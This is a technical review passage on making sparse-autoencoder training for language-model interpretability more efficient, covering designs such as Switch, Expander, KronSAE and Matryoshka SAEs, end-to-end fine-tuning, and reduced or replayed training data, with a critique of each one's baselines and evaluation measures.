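These results depend on very weak baselines. To match FLOPs, Xu and colleagues gave the TopK and Gated SAEs only 768 latents, no more than the number of entries in the activation. An SAE that narrow can't separate more features than there are entries, which is what people want SAEs for. Training a full-width TopK SAE would also have been feasible. At 768 latents, SAE training takes about 7 million FLOPs per token, while producing the activations takes about 113 million, so widening the SAE 32-fold would have raised total compute only 2.8-fold.

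The Switch baseline is also suspicious. Xu and colleagues found that their Switch SAE, with 32 experts and 24,576 latents, failed to beat a TopK SAE with 768 latents. Mudide and colleagues found the same configuration only slightly worse than a full-width TopK SAE at the same layer. It is hard to accept both results unless width barely matters, which contradicts the scaling curves of Gao and colleagues. More likely, Xu and colleagues' Switch SAE was poorly trained. Their Scale SAE with only one active expert was unstable in training, which fits that explanation.

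One measure of redundancy counts how many active latents two tokens share. Xu and colleagues treat less sharing as an improvement in multi-expert SAEs, but the single-expert SAE also has little sharing, which they attribute to similar tokens activating different copies of the same feature. A low value can therefore mean either good separation or heavy duplication.

### Expander SAE: fewer stored numbers

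The Expander SAE gives each latent's direction only a few nonzero entries, at positions chosen at random before training. Its encoder reuses the decoder's weights. On Qwen2.5-3B, a direction may use 7 of 2,048 entries, so the decoder has 293 times fewer learned values than a dense decoder.

So far this saves storage but not encoding time. On one GPU, the 7-entry SAE for Pythia-70M encoded 1.8 million tokens per second, compared with 2.2 million for the dense SAE.

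The abstract of *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the expander SAE at this setting achieves 84% of the dense SAE's loss recovered. The scores are 0.828 for the expander SAE and 0.983 for the dense SAE, so the unrecovered fraction is about ten times as large (0.172 versus 0.017). For Pythia-70M, the added loss can be calculated from the intact and zero-ablated losses given in the paper (3.44 and 12.73 nats).

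| SAE on Pythia-70M, layer 3 | Relative error | Loss recovered | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.342 | 0.947 | 0.49 |
| Expander, 200 of 512 entries | 0.415 | 0.902 | 0.91 |
| Expander, 7 of 512 entries | 0.541 | 0.817 | 1.70 |

Relative error here is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation, without squaring. Even the dense SAE is poor, probably because training used only 200,000 tokens, repeated several times. The ranking might change after training on hundreds of millions of tokens.

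Reconstruction-based measures can mislead when they rank SAEs of different widths. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* also compares an Expander SAE with a dense SAE that is narrow enough to have the same number of learned decoder values. On Llama-3.2-1B, the Expander SAE recovered 0.707 of the loss with 16,384 latents, while the dense SAE recovered 0.767 with 240. The dense SAE is better by that measure, but 240 latents can't represent many of the concepts in a language model.

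Two language models rated the interpretability of 25 latents from each SAE on Pythia-70M, with each latent's SAE design hidden. On a scale of 1 to 5, the dense SAE averaged 3.59, the 200-entry Expander 3.72 and the 7-entry Expander 2.83. The two higher averages each have a margin of error of almost 0.4, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between them. The main experiments include no probing or absorption scores.

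### KronSAE: latents built from pairs

KronSAE divides its encoder into groups. Each group computes m "base" values and n "extension" values from the activation, and every pair of one base and one extension forms a latent. If both values are positive, the latent's strength is the square root of their product. Otherwise, it is zero. For example, a base of 4 and an extension of 9 give a strength of 6.

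In one example from Kurochkin and colleagues, a base value responds to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. Pairing it with an extension for regions and directions yields a latent for geographical directions, while an extension for spiritual concepts yields one for spirituality. The result is less obvious with an extension for names and abbreviations, which yields a latent for steroids and hormones.

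A group produces m × n latents from m + n values, so the encoder's compute relative to an ordinary one is about

(m + n) / (m × n)

This ratio is 8/16, or half, when m = n = 4, but slightly above 1 when m = 1, so that setting saves nothing. Kurochkin and colleagues describe KronSAE as on par with TopK for explained variance when m = 1 and slightly worse at other settings. The settings that reduce compute therefore lose some reconstruction quality, though the gap narrows for wider SAEs in the middle layer. The result also depends on the activation rule. At an L0 of 50, adding the KronSAE encoder to a JumpReLU SAE lowered explained variance from 0.838 to 0.817.

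Interpretability scores, by contrast, improved as m increased, and every KronSAE variant with m of at least 2 matched or beat its baseline. On Gemma 2 2B, KronSAE also tended to show less feature absorption than TopK at equal width and at L0 values from 8 to 64. KronSAE is the only design here with a published absorption result. If a latent can fire only when both its parents fire, that may limit how far a specific latent can displace a general one.

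Part of KronSAE's interpretability gain may come from its latents being simpler. They fired on a narrower range of tokens than TopK's, and Kurochkin and colleagues found that such latents generally score higher, as Heap and colleagues' results would suggest. KronSAE's latents may still be better, but the interpretability score alone can't show whether they are.

The paper reports neither spliced-in loss nor probing results. The missing loss figure matters because explained variance fell slightly, and in the Switch SAE's results, a drop of 0.001 in explained variance accompanied anything from a trivial to a severe decline in model performance.

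### Spending more compute on the encoder

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) argue in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the encoder does too little computation, whereas all these designs are based on the assumption that it does too much. The amortisation gap is the quality an SAE loses by estimating a code in one pass instead of searching for the best one.

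The toy SAE from the start, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows how the gap arises. For the activation (1.3, 1.6), the encoder computes 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06. Keeping the two largest latents, the second and third, gives the reconstruction (1.236, 3.248), which is much too long because both latents account for the same part of the activation. The squared error is 2.72, compared with 0.0064 for the third latent alone.

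Matching pursuit avoids this. It takes the third latent first, which leaves (0.064, −0.048), then adds the first latent at 0.064, and the squared error falls to 0.0023. (If the activation was really built from the first two latents, this is still the wrong pair.)

O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-pass encoder can't recover every sparse code, even when the activation contains enough information to do so. The values the encoder computes before zeroing are linear functions of the activation, so if the activation has 768 entries, those values can vary in only 768 independent ways, however many latents there are. The proof doesn't show how far the encoder falls short on real activations.

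On artificial data with 16 features represented in 8 entries, full sparse coding, which searches for each code step by step, matched the true codes over 10% better than an ordinary SAE. An encoder with a hidden layer (an MLP) did only slightly better than the ordinary SAE when it also had to learn the feature directions. In a simpler test where the true codes were available for training, the MLP overtook the ordinary encoder at about the same total compute regardless of the MLP's width. The ordinary encoder did better below that budget but stopped improving above it, so no compute ratio can be calculated for the higher scores that only the MLP reached.

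The same three approaches on layer 9 of GPT-2, with 16,896 latents and 406 million tokens, gave the following results.

| Encoder | Normalised MSE | L0 | Dead latents | Median interpretability (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative search | 0.070 | about 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The MLP has lower error than the ordinary SAE with fewer active latents (lower L0), but judging by its weights, it takes about six times as much training compute per token. At the slope of the GPT-4 curve, lowering error by 10% takes about 3.5 times the compute, and matching the lower L0 would take some more. Judged by reconstruction alone, using the extra compute to train a wider SAE, or to train the SAE for longer, might have worked as well.

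The MLP improves interpretability much more than it improves error, which is the best argument for the MLP. O'Neill and colleagues say the interpretability gain still needs explaining. The MLP has twice as many dead latents, which the score does not count, and its latents may be simpler. The baseline is a ReLU SAE, so the advantage over TopK is unknown. O'Neill and colleagues also say the iterative search was not well tuned, so its poor results are weak evidence of what such methods can do.

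Another option is to train with the ordinary encoder and search for better codes afterwards. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* tests this with orthogonal matching pursuit, which readjusts the strengths of the chosen latents at every step. The search cut the dense SAE's relative error on Pythia-70M from 0.365 to 0.279, but it processed 207 tokens per second, so a billion tokens would take about 56 days instead of 7 minutes. With 7-entry directions, the search takes about 24 hours for the same amount of text, which is the Expander design's only clear compute saving. A count of training FLOPs includes neither the compute used by the search nor this saving, because the search happens after training.

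### The methods against the measures

Each row below compares a method with the baseline in that method's paper, so results can't be compared across rows. "Known concepts" covers probing and intervention scores.

| Method and compute | Reconstruction error | Spliced-in loss | Known concepts | Interpretability | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch SAE, equal compute per token | Gain | Gain | Untested | Tie | Untested |
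| Switch SAE, equal width, 1/N of the compute | Slight loss on the residual stream, larger loss on attention and MLP outputs | Slight loss on the residual stream, often large loss elsewhere | Untested | Mixed: more true and more false positives | Untested |
| Scale SAE, equal compute, against 768-latent dense SAEs | Gain | Tie or small gain at an L0 of 8 or more | Untested | Gain | Untested |
| Expander SAE, less storage, no faster encoding | Loss | Loss | Untested | Tie at 200 entries, loss at 7 | Untested |
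| KronSAE, over 40% fewer encoder FLOPs | Slight loss | Untested | Untested | Gain | Gain |
| MLP encoder, about 6 times the compute | Gain | Untested | Untested | Gain | Untested |

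## Methods that change the objective or the data, judged by each measure

Researchers can also make SAE training more efficient without reducing the encoder's compute. A different loss may produce more useful latents from the same compute, and SAEs may need fewer training tokens than they usually get. Researchers have evaluated several of these methods with SAEBench, so the evidence covers more measures than it does for encoder designs, though those measures also conflict more.

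### How nested losses work

Each nested group in a Matryoshka SAE contains the smaller ones, so a group of size m is the first m latents, and it must reconstruct the activation alone. Bussmann and colleagues add up the errors:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the chosen sizes m, ending with the full width. The earliest latents affect every term, while the last ones affect only the full-width term.

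In the "Lily" example, suppose the directions p ("female") and q (particular to Lily) are perpendicular and of length 1, the general latent for female words is in the first group, and the Lily latent is in the second. If the general latent fires on "Lily", the first group reconstructs p and leaves an error of 1. The Lily latent then adds q, which reduces the error to 0, so the total is 1. If the Lily latent has absorbed the "female" direction and points along p + q, the general latent doesn't fire and the first group reconstructs nothing. The errors are then 2 and 0, for a total of 2. An ordinary SAE has zero error either way, so its training favors absorption, which uses one latent fewer, whereas the nested loss adds 1 to the error when absorption occurs.

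The example also shows why Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse. The first group's error stays in the loss even when the full SAE reconstructs perfectly, so training reduces the full SAE's accuracy somewhat to improve the reconstructions that use only the first groups.

Bussmann and colleagues say the increase in training time is modest and depends on the number of groups. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses five groups, so the nested reconstructions involve 1/32, 3/32, 7/32, 15/32 and all of the latents, which add up to 1.81 times the width. Computing each reconstruction from scratch with dense kernels takes 81% more work in three of the six computations of a training step, or about 41% more in total. Keeping a running total and adding one group at a time takes almost no extra compute. At equal width and equal tokens, a Matryoshka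 SAE can therefore use nearly the same compute as a BatchTopK SAE.

Bussmann and colleagues also want one SAE to replace the usual sweep over several widths. Training separate SAEs of those five sizes would take 1.81 times the compute of training the widest one alone, so using a single SAE saves at most 45% of the sweep's compute.

### Matryoshka SAEs on eight measures

Karvonen and colleagues found that, among SAEs with 65,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of SAEBench's eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Their lead was clearest at L0 values from 40 to 200 and often disappeared above that. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven designs on loss recovered when L0 was below 100, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated. Most designs scored about the same on loss recovered at L0 values between 100 and 500.

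Ghosh and colleagues trained both designs with SAEBench's settings and found the same pattern. The table gives their scores for SAEs with an L0 of 80, each trained on 500 million tokens.

| Measure | BatchTopK, 16,384 latents | BatchTopK, 65,536 latents | Matryoshka, 16,384 latents | Matryoshka, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.821 | 0.831 | 0.849 | 0.820 |
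| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.250 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.765 | 0.731 | 0.806 | 0.782 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.354 | 0.261 | 0.459 | 0.433 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| RAVEL | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.607 |
| Unlearning | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.034 | 0.062 |

At the larger width, the Matryoshka SAE fails to recover 1.3% of the loss, compared with 1.0% for BatchTopK, so it adds about 30% more loss. If added loss fell as compute to the power −0.1, BatchTopK would match the Matryoshka SAE with about a fourteenth of the compute, which would make the nested loss very inefficient by this measure.

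Some of the five wins are more convincing than others. Chanin's audit found that SCR and TPP failed basic validity checks, and the SCR advantage disappeared when Karvonen and colleagues tested Pythia-160M. The probing gap of 0.051 is not far above the noise threshold for a single run. On RAVEL, BatchTopK wins at the smaller width. The evidence on absorption is the strongest because the gap is more than tenfold at both widths, but that test covers only the first letters of words.

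### When more compute lowers the score

In the table, quadrupling the width of the BatchTopK SAE quadruples its training compute, raises absorption from 0.093 to 0.250 and lowers SCR from 0.354 to 0.261. Karvonen and colleagues saw both trends in most of their own designs and in the Gemma Scope SAEs up to 1 million latents. The exceptions on SCR were Matryoshka SAEs, which generally improved with width, and ReLU SAEs, which started with the lowest scores and improved.

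When Karvonen and colleagues tried removing between 5 and 500 latents in the SCR test, scores still declined with width in designs without nested groups. The decline therefore doesn't seem to be just an artefact of removing a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a wide SAE. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wider SAEs split or absorb general concepts, so no small group of latents contains the whole concept.

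This rules out an ordinary cost ratio, because training a larger BatchTopK SAE moves its SCR further from the Matryoshka SAE's 0.433.

SAEBench compared SAEs trained on equal numbers of tokens, not with equal compute. To match compute, an experimenter could compare an SAE with 65,000 latents trained on 500 million tokens, one with 16,000 latents trained on 2 billion, and one with 4,000 latents trained on 8 billion. Each run needs a learning-rate schedule of its own length, and all the SAEs need nearly the same L0. The experimenter must also decide whether to count the compute used to generate activations, because the language model needs 16 times as much for 8 billion tokens as for 500 million. Comparing two designs at three compute budgets, three widths, three values of L0 and three seeds takes 162 SAEs.

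In such a test, extra tokens might widen the narrow SAE's lead on SCR, or they might remove it, because SCR fell during training in Chanin's BatchTopK runs.

### Training on the language model's predictions

The ordinary training loss depends only on the activation, not on its effect on the language model's output. In 2024, Braun and colleagues proposed end-to-end training, which splices the reconstruction into the language model at every training step. Its loss combines MSE with the resulting KL divergence.

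End-to-end training takes much more language-model compute than ordinary training. Ordinary training needs one forward pass to produce the activations, while end-to-end training needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, counts as four times the compute. Ordinary training can also stop the forward pass at the chosen layer, which halves the compute for a middle layer, and it can use the same activations to train several SAEs. For six SAEs on a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training takes up to 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times as much language-model compute.

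An efficient implementation would need about half of that. The two forward passes are identical up to the SAE, so the second only has to run the later layers. The language model's weights are also frozen, so the backward pass can skip their gradients and takes about as much compute as a forward pass through the same layers.

Karvonen tested a shorter version, which trains on MSE for 475 million tokens and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million:

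loss = ½ (MSE + α × KL), with α = MSE / KL

The program recalculates α on every batch. If MSE is 200 and KL is 0.4, α is 500 and each term contributes half of the loss, which is still 200. Because the loss keeps its old scale, settings such as the sparsity penalty still work.

This short fine-tuning cut the added loss by 20 to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At an L0 of 20, it did worse and had not converged. The halved time implies that an end-to-end step took about 2.1 times as long as an ordinary step in Karvonen's setup, which ran the whole language model even for ordinary training. Fine-tuning on the last 5% of the tokens therefore adds about 6% to ordinary training time.

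Judged by spliced-in loss, the mixed loss makes training much more efficient. If added loss fell as compute to the power −0.1, even the 20% reduction would otherwise take about nine times the compute. Judged by MSE, there is no reason to expect any gain, because ordinary training already minimises MSE and the mixed loss gives half its weight to KL. Training on KL alone gave almost the same spliced-in loss as the mixed loss but a significantly worse MSE. Many different activations can lead to the same predictions, so KL alone does not keep the reconstruction close to the original.

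The error that fine-tuning removes seems simple. A rank-2 adapter, which is a very small trained correction to the SAE's weights, gave more than half the benefit. Adapters placed after the SAE also helped, but they added little if the SAE had already been fine-tuned. If a new method beats its baseline by 20% on spliced-in loss, a short fine-tune of the baseline might close the gap, so it is fairer to fine-tune both before comparing them.

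Results on the other SAEBench measures were mixed. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR. Fine-tuned TopK SAEs changed less, improving on SCR and TPP but getting worse on RAVEL and unlearning. SAEs with full end-to-end training did noticeably worse on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR, even though their spliced-in loss was similar.

Karvonen suggests that the order of the data may be responsible. The KL term requires whole texts, so the program can't shuffle activations from different texts together, and each batch contains many related tokens. However, increasing the fine-tuning batch from 2 texts to 32 made little difference. End-to-end SAEs might also represent the model's computation more faithfully but in a form that scores poorly on these tests, and SAEBench can't be used to check whether they do.

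### Penalising latents that are mixtures

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, changes the loss to make latents more "atomic", meaning that each should represent a single concept. A second, much smaller SAE learns to rebuild the main SAE's decoder directions from a few shared parts. The main SAE then pays a penalty for every latent whose direction is easy to rebuild:

penalty = exp(−error / σ²)

When σ² = 1, the penalty is 0.90 for a direction that the small SAE reconstructs with a squared error of 0.1, and 0.45 for one with an error of 0.8. Training alternates between 10 steps for the main SAE and 5 for the small one.

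On layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 100 million tokens, the penalty raised squared error by 9.3%. The spliced-in loss was 3.1% above the intact model's loss, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. The added loss rose from 0.087 to about 0.108 nats, a 24% increase, though Levinson calls the extra 0.6 percentage points modest. The mean explanation score improved by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

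This method scores worse on both MSE and spliced-in loss, and it also takes more compute. Levinson gives no compute figures, but the extra compute is roughly 37% if each batch has 4,096 tokens and the small SAE runs over the whole decoder for every batch.

The gain in explanation scores is also less certain than it appears. The latent from the SAE with the penalty scored higher in only 51.6% of the matched pairs. This improvement is highly significant across 20,456 pairs, but all the pairs come from the same two SAEs, so the test does not account for variation between training runs.

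Levinson also reports that latents fired together 7.5% less than in the ordinary SAE, as measured by a coefficient that averaged 0.00227 for that SAE. Four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215. Compared with those, the reduction would be only about 2%, unless Levinson measured them differently.

In Levinson's examples, the ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", with an explanation score of 0.727. The new SAE had separate latents for "too" meaning "excessively", which scored 0.681, and "too" meaning "also", which scored 0.174. Separating the two senses may well be an improvement, but the new latents are harder to explain than the one they replaced. Splitting a latent can also leave the SAE with no general one, which the Matryoshka loss tries to prevent. An absorption test would help settle whether the penalty causes this, but Levinson doesn't report one.

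### Training on fewer tokens

Many of the scores that Karvonen and colleagues tracked during training had nearly levelled off after 50 million of 500 million tokens. A sparse autoencoder trained on only 50 million tokens would probably score better than those snapshots if its learning rate were lowered before the end, because the full run lowered the rate only in its last fifth.

Ghosh and colleagues trained separate SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Here are the results for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80 on Gemma 2 2B.

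| Measure | 5 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.785 | 0.838 | 0.831 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.101 | 0.117 | 0.250 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.793 | 0.739 | 0.731 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.330 | 0.339 | 0.261 |
| RAVEL | 0.556 | 0.566 | 0.584 |

The SAE trained on 50 million activations beats the full one on four of these six measures. Anyone who compared a new training method at 50 million tokens with a published baseline at 500 million could therefore report a tenfold saving in tokens, even if the method had no effect. Some of the gaps are within the noise, but a tie at a tenth of the tokens would also look like a tenfold saving.

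Loss recovered and RAVEL are the only measures on which the longest run scores best throughout. The SAE trained on 5 million activations leaves 2.0% of the loss unrecovered, twice as much as the SAE from the full run (1.0%), so the gap in loss recovered is larger than it looks.

Absorption more than doubles between 50 and 500 million activations. One possible reason is that the SAE must learn a latent for "snake" before that latent can fire in place of the one for words that start with S. Low absorption may therefore mean only that the SAE has not yet learned many specific latents.

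The early plateau also depends on the number of latents. A rule that 50 million tokens are enough for 16,000 latents doesn't apply to Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents, which needed about 10 billion tokens before the probed features began to develop.

It is unclear how much compute the smaller budgets saved. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation once. Both can't be true, because at their batch size of 2,048, a single pass takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million. Their program also ran the language model on the full stream of text and kept 1, 5 or 10% of the activations. Stopping after 5 million tokens would also save language model compute, but the activations would come from a hundredth as much text and be less varied.

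The choice of activations also affects the scores. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a rule that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. The rule gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but lower loss recovered. It favours unusually large activations, and it changed the sparsity. With 5 million activations and 16,384 latents, the BatchTopK SAE had an L0 of 51 instead of 80 when tested on ordinary text. A lower L0 often makes latents easier to interpret, so part of the gain may come from the lower L0 rather than from better data.

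### Replaying stored activations

Another way to make training more efficient is to store a smaller set of activations and train on it repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, ICML 2026) held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were unique. Its main SAEs were BatchTopK with an L0 of 32, trained on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The paper then identifies the smallest stored set that gave an explained variance within 0.005 of the best. The results below are for 1.28 billion training tokens.

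| Width | Best FVE | Smallest sufficient set | Reduction in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64-fold |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32-fold |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16-fold |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8-fold |

The necessary set doubles each time the width doubles, so the saving is smallest for the SAEs that take the most compute. At two bytes per entry, 1.28 billion activations take up 10.5 terabytes and 40 million take up 0.33 terabytes.

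Replay reduces the compute spent running the language model but not the compute spent training the SAE, because the number of training steps stays the same. A forward pass through 15 of Llama's 32 layers takes about 6.5 billion FLOPs per token, and training the SAE with 32,000 latents takes about 1.6 billion with dense kernels. Producing 1/32 as many activations therefore cuts total compute about 4.5-fold for one SAE. If ten SAEs share the activations, the reduction is only about 1.4-fold.

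To describe the diminishing value of repetition, Koriagin and colleagues convert the stored set into an equivalent number of fresh activations:

N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique activations, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant for how soon repetition stops helping. If R* were 20, then 40 million activations used 32 times would be equivalent to about 670 million fresh ones, roughly half of the 1.28 billion processed in total. The fitted R* shrinks by about 30% each time the width doubles, so repetition helps wider SAEs less.

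However, the tolerance of 0.005 is generous. For the SAE with 32,000 latents, doubling the training from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens raised FVE only from 0.6803 to 0.6810, so half the training, with no replay, would also have counted as sufficient. On Python code, halving the tolerance doubled the size of the set required.

Explained variance is also a poor measure of how well an SAE learns rare features. Suppose a feature occurs on one token in 10 million. An SAE trained on 1.28 billion fresh tokens sees about 128 examples of it, while one trained on 40 million tokens repeated 32 times sees only about four distinct examples. If tokens are independent, a set of 10 million has a 37% chance of containing none. Having so few examples, or none, would change FVE far too little to notice.

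Koriagin and colleagues ran other tests on SAEs trained for 640 million tokens. Automated interpretability levelled off at 40, 160 and 160 million unique activations for the three widths tested, while FVE levelled off at 20, 40 and 80 million. The storage saving is therefore 4- to 16-fold by interpretability and 8- to 32-fold by FVE. Sparse probing scores barely changed with the number of unique activations, so they can't be used to choose that number. Absorption got worse at two of the three widths as the number grew, as it did with more tokens in Ghosh and colleagues' table.

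### Whether the same features return

An SAE trained on fewer tokens may match the scores of the one trained on 500 million tokens but have different latents. To check, Ghosh and colleagues paired each of its latents with one from the 500-million-token SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

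| Activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Having the same partner is by itself weak evidence that the paired latents respond to the same inputs. In one ReLU pair with a similarity of about 0.5, the small-budget latent responded to medical words and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

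Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents by a similar standard. With 42% as a realistic ceiling, a shared percentage of 28.9% is less alarming than it looks, but 2.2% is still very low.

The true overlap may also be lower than the table suggests. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights, and then some of the similarity comes from the shared start rather than from learning the same feature.

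This drop in agreement hardly affects the usual scores, but it matters to anyone publishing a claim about a particular latent, because a replication might not find that latent. Changing the training loss doesn't necessarily help. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee the same features across runs.

More data may not fully solve the problem either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it ends up with the same features as one trained on all of it, but only if there is a single best set of features and training finds it. Full-length runs disagree with each other, which suggests that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.
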